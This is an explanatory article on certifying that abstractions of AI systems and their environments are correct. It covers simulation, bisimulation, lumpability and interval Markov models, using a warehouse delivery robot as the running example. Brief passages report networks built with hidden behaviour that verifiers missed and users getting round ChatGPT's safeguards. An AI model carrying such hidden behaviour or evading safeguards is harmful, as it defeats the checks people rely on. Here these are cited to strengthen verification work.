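# Certifying abstractions: how a high-level description of an AI system or its environment can be shown to be right

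## What an abstraction is, and what it means to certify one

An abstraction is a simpler description that stands in for a detailed system. A metro map, for example, keeps the order of a railway's stations but leaves out the distances between them. In artificial intelligence (AI), the detailed system is usually either a trained neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numbers set during training, or the physical surroundings in which an AI system acts. Engineers use abstractions to prove things about such systems, and researchers use them to explain how a network turns inputs into outputs.

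Both uses depend on the description matching what it describes. A computer may prove that a robot never hits anyone in a simplified model of a warehouse, and a researcher may offer a clear ten-line algorithm as an explanation of a network. But the robot could still hit someone in the real warehouse, and the network could be doing something other than the algorithm. Nobody has learned anything about the real warehouse or network until someone shows that the description matches it. Certifying an abstraction means showing that match with evidence that another person can check.

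### Systems, descriptions and the map between them

The low-level system is the program, physical process, or network being described. For a network, this means its weights and activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output). The high-level description is a simpler model of that system, with fewer states or variables. A state map is a function that sends each low-level state to the high-level state that represents it. Strictly speaking, the abstraction is the description and the map together, because a label like "near a worker" has no definite meaning until a map fixes which physical situations it covers. If one map counts distances up to two metres as "near" and another counts distances up to three, a result that holds under one may fail under the other.

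*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse while avoiding workers and other machines. A simplified version of that warehouse has six detailed states. In two, the robot is in a clear aisle, at either the near end or the far end. In two more, it is near a worker, who either faces the robot or has turned away. The last two are a collision and a delivery. The high-level description has four states: clear, near a worker, collision, and delivered. The state map sends both aisle states to "clear" and both worker states to "near a worker", and it leaves collision and delivery as they are.

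The map discards the robot's place in the aisle and the direction the worker is looking. Whether this matters depends on the probabilities of moving from each state to the next. If a worker who has turned away is no more likely to step into the robot's path than one facing the robot, "near a worker" is enough to predict what follows. If the risk differs, no single probability in the four-state description is right for both situations.

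A short equation captures what a good match looks like. Write *f* for one step of the low-level system, *F* for one step of the description and φ for the state map. Then for every low-level state *x*:

φ(*f*(*x*)) = *F*(φ(*x*))

The equation means that letting the system take a step and then summarising the result gives the same answer as summarising first and then letting the description take the step. When chance is involved, both sides are probability distributions over the high-level states. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) call a general version of this equation "the fundamental rule of abstraction". Their version also covers interventions, in which an experimenter forces a variable to take some value. Exact equality is rare in practice, and much of the work on certification concerns how to weaken the requirement without making it useless.

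A specification is a precise statement of the behaviour that is required or forbidden, such as "eventually deliver, and never collide". A verifier is a program that proves or disproves that a model meets a specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to a verifier: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. The verifier outputs yes or no. A no typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property, and some tools provide a proof with a yes.

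The verifier takes both models as given, and the procedure never compares the environment model with the environment itself. *Sciduction* (2012), an earlier work on verification, notes that people usually write that model by hand, and that verification misses bugs when they get it wrong.

### Why not check the system itself?

Occasionally it is feasible to skip the high-level description and verify the low-level system directly. The oldest benchmark in neural network verification is an aircraft collision-avoidance controller called ACAS Xu, which has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The inputs all mean something to a pilot, such as distance, angle and speed, so the controller's designers could write down sensible properties to verify. One of these, described in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), is that the network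 must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing.

Larger systems are much harder. Verifying a neural network is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Annual competitions show how far the tools get. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 3,618 test problems over 553 networks, and still call neural network verification an open problem. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but only 18 of the problems involve it. Today's language models are built on a type of network called a transformer and have billions of parameters. For one benchmark, the proposers had to shrink the transformers to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

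Positions and pixel brightnesses are continuous, so even a small robot has more states than any list could hold, and a verifier has to handle whole ranges of values at once. Simple methods for doing so can produce bounds too wide to prove anything. Neural networks also lack readable variables. No weight in a vision network is labelled "worker", so the rule "never hit a worker" doesn't refer to anything in the network. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between the concepts in a specification and the vectors in a network the embedding gap. Even a yes-or-no input causes problems. If 0 encodes "yes" and 1 encodes "no", a verifier that considers the whole range in between will waste effort on meaningless values such as 0.97.

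The physical world is even harder to describe. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible to list the relevant variables, let alone their possible behaviours. At the other extreme, in *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) imagine testing a simple robot in a simulation of the quantum dynamics of the whole planet. No computer could run that simulation, and most questions about the robot could be answered without it.

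Even a verifier that checks a network "directly" usually reads a converted copy of it and tries to prove facts about that copy under exact arithmetic. But the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, and the order in which it adds them can change the result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour that only certain hardware or software settings trigger, and every verifier they tested missed at least some of it. The "direct" check was therefore also a check of an abstraction, though a more detailed one, and nobody had proved that this abstraction matched the running system.

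### Two things called a world model

Much of the literature on this problem uses the term "world model", which causes confusion. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together. For certification, the important distinction is between a model that people use to check an AI system and a model that the AI system has formed internally.

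The four-state warehouse is a world model used for checking. An operator might run the robot in it as a sandbox before deployment, or give it to a verifier, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes. The model may be hand-written or learned from data. Here the low-level system is the warehouse itself, and certification means showing that the warehouse behaves as the model predicts. Nobody has a complete description of the warehouse to compare the model with, only a limited set of observations. In Delgrange's example, the robot trains mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut that could earn it a high reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the forklifts that use it don't appear in the training data.

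For a model inside the AI system, the low-level system is the network. Researchers have all of its weights and can rerun it at will. Certifying the model means showing that the network actually uses it in its computation, as the researcher claims. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets out criteria for this. They start by requiring that a simple function, such as a weighted sum, can recover the state of the world from the network's activations. For the delivery robot, such a function would compute "near a worker" from the activations whenever a worker is near.

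That much is easy to satisfy by accident. The same function might work on the raw camera image, in which case the network has added nothing. The task might require the information, for instance if the network has to report nearby workers. Or the information may sit in activations that the rest of the network does not use. With enough activations, some weighted sum of them will probably track some simple fact about the world. Li and colleagues therefore add a causal condition: changing the internal state must change the output in the way the model predicts. They cite a network trained to predict the next character in product reviews, in which earlier researchers had found one neuron that tracked the writer's mood. Fixing that neuron's value made the generated text positive or negative, depending on the value chosen. Interchange interventions develop the same idea by replacing part of a network's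 internal state with values from a run on another input.

A high-level model can pass the causal test and still be an incomplete account of the network. Researchers studying a network that plays the board game Othello found an internal representation of the board, but also a collection of brittle rules of thumb that influenced its moves. An explanation that mentioned only the board representation would be readable and partly right, but unsafe to rely on because it would omit those rules.

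Li and colleagues ask only whether a network represents the current state of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask about prediction, and their method never looks inside the network. They prove that anyone who can query an agent's choices can recover the environment's transition probabilities from them, provided that the agent is good enough at reaching sequences of goals in a finite environment that it observes fully. If the agent achieves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible success rate on goals with up to *n* steps, the recovered estimate of a probability *P* is off by at most

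√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate for a transition with a true probability of 50 percent is within about 7.5 percentage points of that value. For a true probability of 1 percent, the bound is about 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself, so the estimate could be zero. The bound therefore guarantees least for rare mishaps, which are often what a safety case is about.

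The two kinds of world model also need separate certificates. A researcher could prove that the robot's network steers by an internal floor plan even if that floor plan were wrong, for example because it left out the forklifts.

### What a certificate has to contain

A certificate is evidence that a stated relation holds between a description and a system, on a stated domain and within a stated error. Someone else must be able to check this evidence. A certificate therefore has seven entries: the system, the description, the state map, the relation, the domain, the error and the evidence.

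A benchmark in the 2026 competition fills in all of them. It concerns a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A set of linear formulas, one for each region of the input space, replaces the network, and the task is to check whether the network's output always stays within a fixed band around the formula. The table compares this case with a certificate one might write for the delivery robot.

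| Entry | Delivery robot | Taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| System | The physical warehouse, with the robot in it | A network of 203,000 parameters: an image generator joined to the steering controller |
| Description | Four states and the chances of moving between them | A set of linear formulas |
| State map | Six detailed states into four groups | Each input stays as it is and selects the formula for its region |
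| Relation | Predicted chances agree with actual ones | Output lies in a band around the formula |
| Domain | One warehouse, on the shifts that the operator observed | A region of position, heading and two numbers that vary the scene |
| Error | A stated number of percentage points per step | The width of the band |
| Evidence | Logged runs and a statistical bound | A verifier's proof |

In the "system" entry for the aircraft, the benchmark uses an image generator in place of a real camera because the verifier cannot analyze the camera. A proof would therefore cover only the controller's responses to generated pictures of a taxiway. Extending it to real pictures would require another certificate for the generator.

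Errors need the same care. In earlier years the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this was a mistake because a tolerance on the inputs changes the problem, so one tool could correctly prove a property that another correctly refuted. Since 2026 the input of a counterexample has to meet the constraints exactly. It also matters whether an error applies to one step or to a whole run. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, if a model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a guarantee proved in the model over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With an ε of 1 percent and 100 steps, this lower bound is about 37 percent.

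Someone else can easily check a refutation by running the network on the counterexample. A proof that no counterexample exists is far more complicated, and the programs that produce such proofs are large and have bugs. One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof in a form that a small, separate program can check, so that people need to trust only the checker. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes such a checker that is itself proved correct, and warns that tools which give probabilistic guarantees still lack an equivalent. The need for such checkers is growing. The tool that came second in the 2026 competition was, by its makers' account, "vibe-coded" with an AI coding assistant over two months, and reading its source code is unlikely to establish that its answers are right.

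### Proof, statistical bound, test

Evidence comes in three grades, and certificates are easy to misread when the grade is unclear.

A proof covers every case in the domain, including cases nobody has thought of. For the taxiing aircraft, that means all of the infinitely many combinations of position and heading in the region. The proof gives no assurance outside the region.

A statistical bound covers a stated distribution of cases and leaves a stated chance of being wrong. If the operator logs 3,000 independent occasions on which the robot passes a worker and sees no collision, then, with 95 percent confidence, the chance of a collision per pass is below about 0.1 percent. In general, *n* independent trials without a failure support a bound of roughly 3/*n* at that confidence level. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car which drives a million miles without needing its test driver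 probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. This is a little generous, since a car with exactly that failure rate would drive a million miles without a failure about 37 percent of the time. They also raise a more serious reservation, that the bound holds only while conditions stay the same. If other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, the million miles no longer represent the conditions the car faces.

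Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept an estimate that is guaranteed to converge to the true bound as computing time increases. But unless we know how fast it converges, we can't tell how far off the estimate is when the robot is deployed, so it is safer to rank such an estimate below a bound.

Test results without a bound are the weakest grade, and the most common. Testers choose some cases, perhaps very cleverly, and report what happened. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. The testers had no distribution from which to generalise, and the users were looking for whatever the testers had missed. A list of inputs on which an explanation of a network gave the right answer is equally weak evidence, however long the list, unless somebody can say how the inputs were chosen and what share of all inputs they represent.

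## Choosing the relation to certify, and what each one lets you conclude

The "relation" entry of a certificate determines which facts about the description also hold for the system. A weak relation may carry over only facts of the form "this never happens". A stronger one also carries over "this can happen", or exact probabilities, but it is harder to establish, and doing so may be impossible for a physical warehouse. Most of these relations are older than modern AI. Computer scientists devised them to compare programs, except for one that comes from probability theory.

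### Simulation: matching every step of the system

The computer scientist Robin Milner set out the basic idea in a handwritten memo of 1970, which the blog post *where simulation came from* (2025) reproduces. Programmers often store data in a form the machine handles quickly, such as arrays of characters, while thinking about it in a more natural form, such as strings of text. Milner's example is a program that replaces every occurrence of one character with a piece of text, so replacing "o" with "bar" turns "foo" into "fbarbar". It is awkward to state what the array version should do, and harder to prove that it does it. Milner proposed comparing it with "the ideal program that never got written", which works on strings, by writing down a map from the real program's states to the ideal program's states. If every step of the real program matches a step of the ideal one under this map, a proof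 that the ideal program is correct is also a proof for the real one. The verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel, uses the same idea.

Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, published the relation under the name "simulation". The modern definition, as Larsen, Schilling and Srba, in *Simulation Relations and Applications in Formal Methods*, give it, applies to transition systems. A transition system is a set of states with arrows for the steps that are possible, and it has no probabilities. To show that a description simulates a system, a certifier pairs low-level states with description states and checks three things:

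1. Paired states agree on everything the specification mentions. A collision can only have "collision" as its partner.
2. Every state in which the system can start has a partner in which the description can start.
3. If *x* has the partner *s*, and the system can step from *x* to *x*′, then the description can step from *s* to some partner of *x*′.

A state map pairs each *x* with φ(*x*) in advance, so the third check takes a single pass over the system's arrows. Checking each arrow separately is enough to cover runs of any length, because matching the system's first step leaves both sides in paired states, from which the description can match the next step, and so on. Park (1981), in *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences*, proved a version of this for automata, which are machines that accept or reject sequences of symbols. If one automaton can match every move of another, it accepts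 every finite sequence that the other accepts.

The literature uses "simulates" in both directions. In Milner's memo the real program simulates the ideal one, and in Park's paper "M simulates M′" means that M′ matches the moves of M. In current usage the side that matches the other's moves simulates it, so the description simulates the system. Readers of a certificate should check which side's steps the other must match.

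A description that simulates the system is a sound abstraction, because it allows every behaviour the system can show and possibly more. If an exhaustive search of the description finds no run that reaches a bad state, the system can't reach one either, because any such run of the system would have a matching run in the description. In the four-state description of the delivery robot, for example, the only arrow into "collision" starts from "near a worker", so the real robot cannot collide without first being near a worker. An alarm that sounds in that state will therefore sound before any collision.

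The property "can reach a good state" need not carry down from the description to the system. Suppose pallets block the middle of the aisle, the robot starts at the near end, and the delivery point is at the far end. The state map sends both ends to "clear", so the description has an arrow from "clear" to "delivered", and the robot can deliver in the description but not in the warehouse. Any grouping of states preserves reachability upwards, from the system to its grouped version, as Larsen and colleagues point out, but showing that it also carries down takes more work.

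For the same reason, a counterexample found in a sound abstraction may be a false alarm. The description may reach the bad state by a path the low-level system can't follow, such as one that jumps from one end of the aisle to the other. Somebody has to replay the path on the low-level system before treating it as a real fault.

A system can also pass by doing nothing. A robot that never leaves its charging station takes no steps, so any description that can start there simulates it, and the robot satisfies every "never" specification. Larsen and colleagues discuss a remedy called the modal transition system, which marks some arrows in a description as "may" and some of those also as "must". The system may take only steps that match a "may" arrow, and it has to be able to take every "must" step. In their vending machine example, a machine that does nothing meets a specification that merely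 allows coins, coffee and tea. It fails if the specification requires the machine to accept a coin and then be able to serve coffee, with tea optional, while machines that do both pass with or without tea. For the delivery robot, a path of "must" arrows from "clear" to "delivered" would establish that delivery is possible in the warehouse.

### Bisimulation: matching steps in both directions

Bisimulation adds a fourth check. If *x* has the partner *s*, and the description can step from *s* to *s*′, then the system must be able to step from *x* to some partner of *s*′. The blocked aisle fails this check because the description can step from "clear" to "delivered", but the system cannot step from the near end of the aisle to any partner of "delivered".

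Larsen and colleagues also describe the two relations as games. One player moves a token through the system, and the other has to copy each move with a second token in the description. The description simulates the system if the copier can always match the move. The bisimulation game differs only in that, before each round, the first player may swap the tokens, so that the copier has to match a move of the description in the system.

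When a bisimulation exists, "never reaches a bad state" and "can reach a good state" each hold for the system exactly when they hold for the description. If the system and the description each have exactly one possible next step in every state, the two relations coincide, and the equation φ(*f*(*x*)) = *F*(φ(*x*)) from the previous section establishes both. The relations can differ when more than one next step is possible.

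Bisimulation requires more than showing that the system and the description simulate each other. Suppose that in the description the robot enters an aisle where it can either wait or deliver. In the real warehouse it may enter that same aisle or a blocked one, where it can only wait. Each simulates the other, because the description can match waiting in the blocked aisle by waiting in the open one, and the warehouse can match the description by always choosing the open aisle. But "wherever the robot goes, it can still deliver" is true of the description and false of the warehouse. No bisimulation exists, because the first player can move the robot into the blocked aisle, swap tokens and then deliver, which the second player cannot match from the blocked aisle.

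The statement that failed combines a claim about every run ("wherever it goes") with a claim about some run ("it can"). For finite systems, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of CTL\*, a logic that can combine both kinds of claim freely. States that merely simulate each other are guaranteed to agree only on formulas that don't switch between the two kinds. So a certifier who cares about a robot getting stuck should require a bisimulation rather than a pair of simulations.

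Bisimulation is, surprisingly, faster to compute than simulation. For a system with *n* states and *m* arrows, finding the best grouping up to bisimulation takes time proportional to *m* log *n*, while the algorithms that Larsen and colleagues cite for simulation take time proportional to *mn*. With a million states and ten million arrows, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 200 million operations against ten trillion. A weaker requirement than either is that two states allow exactly the same sequences of steps, but deciding this is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. The drawback of bisimulation is that it merges fewer states than simulation, so the description may end up almost as large as the system.

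### Sound and complete

An abstraction is sound for a property if the property holds in the system whenever it holds in the description. It is complete for the property if the converse is true, so that a property that fails in the description also fails in the system. Simulation makes an abstraction sound for "never" properties but usually not complete, since the description may contain bad runs that the system lacks. Bisimulation makes an abstraction both sound and complete for every property that CTL\* can express.

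The meaning of both words depends on the property, and authors who write only "sound" tend to have one class of properties in mind. In most work on verification, that class is "never" properties. Research on planning uses a different convention. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance, 2025) includes an example that merges booking a hotel and booking an Airbnb into a single action, "book accommodation". The paper builds on a framework that defines soundness through bisimulation, requiring that every way the detailed world could be has a bisimilar counterpart among the models of the high-level theory. If the high-level theory then implies that a plan can be carried out and reaches its goal, some sequence of detailed actions is guaranteed to do the same. An abstraction that is sound in the verification sense would not support this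 "can" conclusion. A reader who sees "sound abstraction" in a certificate therefore needs to find the definition before relying on the certificate.

### Merging states when steps have probabilities

The chance-free description of the warehouse has an arrow into "collision", so we can't use it to prove that the robot won't collide. It is more useful to ask how likely a collision is, and for that we need to add probabilities to the arrows. This makes the system a Markov chain, which moves at random, with the probabilities of its next step depending only on its current state.

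States of a Markov chain can merge into groups when every state in a group has the same total probability of moving to each group. Mathematicians call this condition lumpability. In symbols, write *P*(*x*, *z*) for the probability of stepping from *x* to *z*. Then for any two states *x* and *y* in the same group, and for every group *G*:

Σ *P*(*x*, *z*) = Σ *P*(*y*, *z*), with both sums running over all *z* in *G*

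In an exercise in *Finite Markov Chains*, Kemeny and Snell (1976) describe the weather in the Land of Oz as nice, rainy or snowy, and ask the reader to merge rain and snow into "not nice". This works because the next day is nice with probability 1/4 after either rain or snow. Merging nice and rainy days would not work, since snow follows a nice day with probability 1/2 but a rainy day with probability 1/4. In general, all the states within a group must have the same probability of moving to each group. Kemeny and Snell proved that if this condition holds, the grouped process is a Markov chain from every starting distribution, and if it fails, there is some starting distribution from which it is not.

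Lumpability does not guarantee that a grouping is useful. Romanello, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities*, note that putting all states into one group always satisfies the condition. The resulting single-state description is accurate, but it does not distinguish a delivery from a collision. The certifier therefore has to decide in advance which states must stay separate.

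Kim Larsen and Arne Skou introduced probabilistic bisimulation, which combines lumpability with labels on the steps. *On Probabilistic Applicative Bisimulation and Call-by-Value λ-Calculi (Long Version)* (2014) restates the definition, which requires that two equivalent states have the same probability of moving into any given group of equivalent states under any given label. For a robot, the labels can be its actions. Two situations might be interchangeable when the robot brakes but not when it accelerates, so they belong in separate groups. Larsen and Skou also gave a logic for such systems. A formula in it can state, for example, that after braking the robot is in a clear aisle with probability at least 0.9. Bernardo, De Nicola and Loreti explain in *Revisiting Bisimilarity and its Modal Logic for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Processes* that this logic characterises the relation,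 so bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas. Rosas and colleagues use bisimulation to shrink simulated test environments without changing anything the agent under test could observe.

In the delivery example, suppose that from either end of the aisle the robot stays somewhere in the aisle with probability 0.6, comes near a worker with probability 0.2 and delivers with probability 0.2. Near a worker, whichever way the worker faces, it collides with probability 0.1 and returns to the aisle with probability 0.9. Collisions and deliveries end the run. These totals satisfy the condition, so the four-state description is exact. It would still be exact if the near end led mostly to workers who face the robot and the far end mostly to workers who have turned away, because only the total probability of coming near a worker has to be the same from both ends.

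Now write *p* for the probability that a run starting in the aisle ends in a collision, and *c* for the probability of a collision on each visit to "near a worker". From the aisle, the robot either stays and faces the same *p* again, or comes near a worker and then collides or returns:

*p* = 0.6*p* + 0.2(*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*)

This simplifies to *p* = *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 0.1, the probability of a collision is 1/11, or about 0.091. A verifier that works on the four states gets exactly the same answer as one that works on all six.

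### When the grouping is not exact

Suppose the robot is more likely to hit a worker who has turned away. In that state it now collides with probability 0.2 and returns with probability 0.8, while the probabilities for a worker who faces it are unchanged. The two states now have different total probabilities of moving to "collision", so they no longer satisfy the condition and no exact four-state description exists.

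The certifier could put the two worker states into separate groups, giving five states, but the new grouping has to pass the test too, and it may not. Suppose the near end of the aisle leads mostly to workers who face the robot and the far end mostly to workers who have turned away. The two ends then have different probabilities of reaching each worker group, so they have to be separated as well, which brings the description back to all six states. In a large system, one small difference can spread this way from group to group, so exact relations often shrink the description less than people hope.

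No amount of observation can confirm exactness, either. Larsen and Skou (1991), in *Bisimulation through probabilistic testing*, showed that tests can tell apart processes that are not bisimilar, but the number of tests needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks. An operator would need to log about 200 passes of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between collision probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 at the usual 5 percent significance level. For 0.10 and 0.11, the operator would need almost 15,000 of each kind, and if the two probabilities were truly equal, no number of passes could confirm it. Lumpability can be proved when the probabilities come from a program or a design document, but measurements alone can't justify certifying it.

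An interval Markov model avoids the problem by giving each step a range of probabilities instead of a single number. *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes* (Jonsson and Larsen, 1991) presents an early version, in which each step carries a set of allowed probabilities. For the robot, "near a worker" leads to "collision" with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2 and back to the aisle with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. The model allows the true value to lie anywhere in the range and to change from one visit to the next. It includes every behaviour of the six-state system, so it does for probabilities what a sound abstraction does for steps. The lower ends of the ranges add something like the "must" arrows, because a return to the aisle has a probability of at least 0.8 and so has to be possible.

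A higher risk on any visit can only raise the overall risk, because a robot that returns to the aisle still has a chance of delivering safely. The overall risk is therefore lowest when every visit has a risk of 0.1 and highest when every visit has a risk of 0.2. Putting these values into *c*/(1 + *c*) gives bounds of 1/11 and 1/6, or about 0.091 and 0.167. The true probability lies between them whichever way the workers face.

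The conclusion a verifier can draw from those bounds depends on the limit in the specification. The upper bound proves that the collision probability stays below a limit of 0.2, and the lower bound proves that it violates a limit of 0.05. A limit of 0.15 falls between the bounds, so the verifier needs more information to tell whether the robot meets it. Suppose the operator can show that, on every visit and whatever happened before, the chance that the worker has turned away is at most 60 percent. Then *c* is at most 0.16, the upper bound falls to about 0.138, and the robot meets the limit.

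Replacing the range with its midpoint can hide a violation of the limit. The model with *c* = 0.15 has four states and gives a single probability, 3/23 or about 0.130, which is below the limit of 0.15. But if the aisle always leads to a worker who has turned away, the true probability is 1/6 and the robot breaks the limit. A reader can't detect this from the averaged model's output, which looks the same as the exact model's.

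Averages can be correct. *Lumpability Abstractions of Rule-based Systems* (2010) distinguishes strong lumpability, where the grouping is right from any starting distribution, from weak lumpability, where it is right only from some. If half of all encounters are with workers who have turned away, independently of what happened earlier, then *c* = 0.15 is correct for every run that starts in the aisle. But the model's accuracy then depends on a fact the model doesn't include. If the share of encounters with workers who have turned away rises above about 76 percent, the true collision probability exceeds 0.15, while the averaged model still returns 0.130. A new shift pattern, or a workbench turned to face the wall, could raise the share that far.

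Romanello and colleagues give the general formula for continuous-time chains, where steps have rates instead of probabilities. The correct average weights each state by the share of time the system spends in it in the long run. Even then, the grouped process need not be a Markov chain, because its next step may depend on how it entered the group. The weights drop out of the formula under what they call ordinary lumpability, the condition that made the first version of the robot example exact. They also describe a different condition, confusingly named "exact lumpability", which concerns the steps into each state instead of the steps out of it. It makes all states in a group equally likely in the long run, so a plain average is correct.

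### Which relation to choose

The choice of relation should start with the specification, since there is no point in certifying conclusions that nobody needs. If the specification only forbids something, a simulation relation is enough. The choice then depends on where the numbers come from. For a program whose code is available, the certifier may be able to prove an exact relation, but for a warehouse known only from logs, the evidence usually supports an interval at most.

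Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes handling an abstraction's error by either building it into the model as intervals or leaving the model alone and tightening the specification. For the robot, the averaged model can be too low by as much as 1/6 − 3/23, or about 0.036. A certifier who knows this could lower the limit from 0.15 to about 0.114. The model's value of 0.130 exceeds the new limit, so the model correctly fails. Abate warns that both methods scale badly, because the algorithms that produce small descriptions are slow and the fast ones produce descriptions with very many states.

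Several other relations build on the ones in the table. Approximate relations allow each step to differ from its match by up to a stated tolerance. Bisimulation metrics measure how far two systems are from being equivalent, rather than only whether they are. Causal abstraction, which researchers use to explain neural networks, also requires the two sides to match when an experimenter intervenes.

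| Relation | What carries over to the system | Cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (sound abstraction) | "Never reaches a bad state", but not "can reach a good state" | One pass over the system's steps if the state map is given; false alarms | The specification only forbids things |
| Modal description with "may" and "must" steps | "Never" from the "may" steps, "can" from the "must" steps | Polynomial time to check; someone has to decide which steps are required | A system that does nothing would be unacceptable |
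| Bisimulation | Both kinds of statement, and mixtures such as "can always still deliver" | Fast to compute, but often merges few states | The low-level system is fully known, and the robot must not get stuck |
| Lumpability or probabilistic bisimulation | Exact probabilities | Polynomial time to check; totals must be exactly equal | The probabilities come from a program or a design |
| Interval Markov model | Upper and lower bounds on probabilities | Some limits fall between the bounds and stay undecided | The probabilities come from measurements, or differ within a group |
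| Averaged model | Nothing, unless the share of time in each merged state is known and stays the same | Very low | Rough estimates, but not certificates |

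## Choosing what the high-level description keeps

A relation such as simulation or bisimulation tests a description that somebody has already chosen, and many different descriptions can pass the same test. Banihashemi and colleagues give the example of a hotel-booking program in which every room has a type (single or double) and a view. One description drops the view, while another drops the type and therefore also the action that converts a single room into a double. Both can be accurate, and which is better depends on the questions people want to ask.

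A description used for certification must be small enough for a verifier to search and readable enough for a person to check that its variables mean what the specification intends. The smallest description may not be the most readable.

### Many models of one environment

Rosas and colleagues study this problem for someone testing an AI agent in a simulated world. They start from the agent's interface, which consists of the actions it can take, the outcomes it can receive, and the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. The agent has no other contact with its environment, so no agent, however capable, can tell apart two simulated worlds with the same interface.

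If a package falls off the back of the delivery robot and hits a worker, the robot may sense nothing, so a world with such accidents can have the same interface as a world without them. If the specification forbids these accidents, the tester has to add them to the list of outcomes.

Many world models can generate the same interface. Each has a set of hidden states, and at every step it draws an outcome and a next state at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the agent's action. Rosas and colleagues call such a model a transducer. Every interface has at least one transducer, whose state is the whole history of actions and outcomes so far. Because that history keeps getting longer, the number of possible states grows with every step.

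Bisimulation shrinks a model by merging histories that lead to the same probabilities for all future outcomes, whatever the agent does next. The resulting model is called the ε-transducer (epsilon-transducer). Rosas and colleagues prove that it is the smallest model whose state contains only information from the past, and that merging equivalent states in any other model of this kind produces the ε-transducer. Two testers who start from different models of this kind and merge equivalent states will therefore end up with the same states, apart from the names. The ε-transducer also sets the limit on what an agent can learn through its interface, because it contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future.

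Rosas and colleagues give the example of a robot with a pack of cards that can see only whether the top card is red or black. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the pack. For 13 cards, a model that tracks the exact order needs 13! states, or about 6.2 billion. They replace it with a count of the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13², or 169, states. This works only until the robot has gone through the whole pack. After that the colours repeat in the same order, which the counts don't record. An exact model has to store the sequence of colours, which takes up to 16,383 states. That is still far fewer than 6.2 billion, but a certificate for the 169-state model would have to cover only runs in which the robot always shuffles before reaching the end of the pack.

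### Smaller models that nobody can read

An interface can have a model smaller than its ε-transducer. A model with a few hidden states may have an ε-transducer with infinitely many, because the ε-transducer's states can contain only what the past reveals, and different pasts can leave an observer with infinitely many different beliefs about the hidden state. Bisimulation may also produce a model larger than the smallest one, since it merges only states that behave identically.

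Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors, and a screen shows which of them are unlocked. The robot can try one door. A guard then resets both locks at random, and the screen shows the new setting. The obvious model has four states: both locked, only the left unlocked, only the right unlocked, and both unlocked. Bisimulation can't merge any of them, because any two differ in the lock on at least one door. No model with three ordinary states works either. Each of the four settings determines a different pair of outcomes for the two doors, and a mixture of states can determine an outcome only if every state in the mixture determines the same one.

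Three states are enough if weights can be negative. Weights of 1 on "only the left unlocked", 1 on "only the right unlocked" and −1 on "both locked" add up to 1. With these weights, the probability that the left door opens is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 − 1 × 0 = 1. The same calculation gives 1 for the right door, so the combination correctly represents "both unlocked".

Rosas and colleagues call such weights quasi-probabilities. They show that whenever the states' predictions are linearly dependent, as they are here, a linear transformation gives an equivalent model with fewer states, and a standard matrix method finds it efficiently. For ordinary probabilities, they know of no general algorithm that reaches the minimum number of states. A robot cannot be in front of two locked doors with a probability of −1, so nobody can read the weights as a belief about the doors or run the model by drawing its states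 at random. The model still gives the right probability for any sequence of outcomes, so it could be used in a calculation that needs only those probabilities.

Choosing a model can involve a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. The model with the fewest states may have no ordinary interpretation. The ε-transducer has one, but it may need many more states. It is also interpretable only in a limited sense, because each state is a group of histories that predict the same future, and people may have no word for what those histories have in common.

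### Models that run backwards

A tester may also want to know how a bad outcome came about, and a description that predicts well may have dropped the information needed to work that out. For example, the averaged four-state model of the warehouse predicts correctly when half of the robot's encounters are with workers who have turned away. But it can't be used to find the probability that a worker who was hit had turned away, which is two thirds because the robot is twice as likely to hit those workers as the ones who face it.

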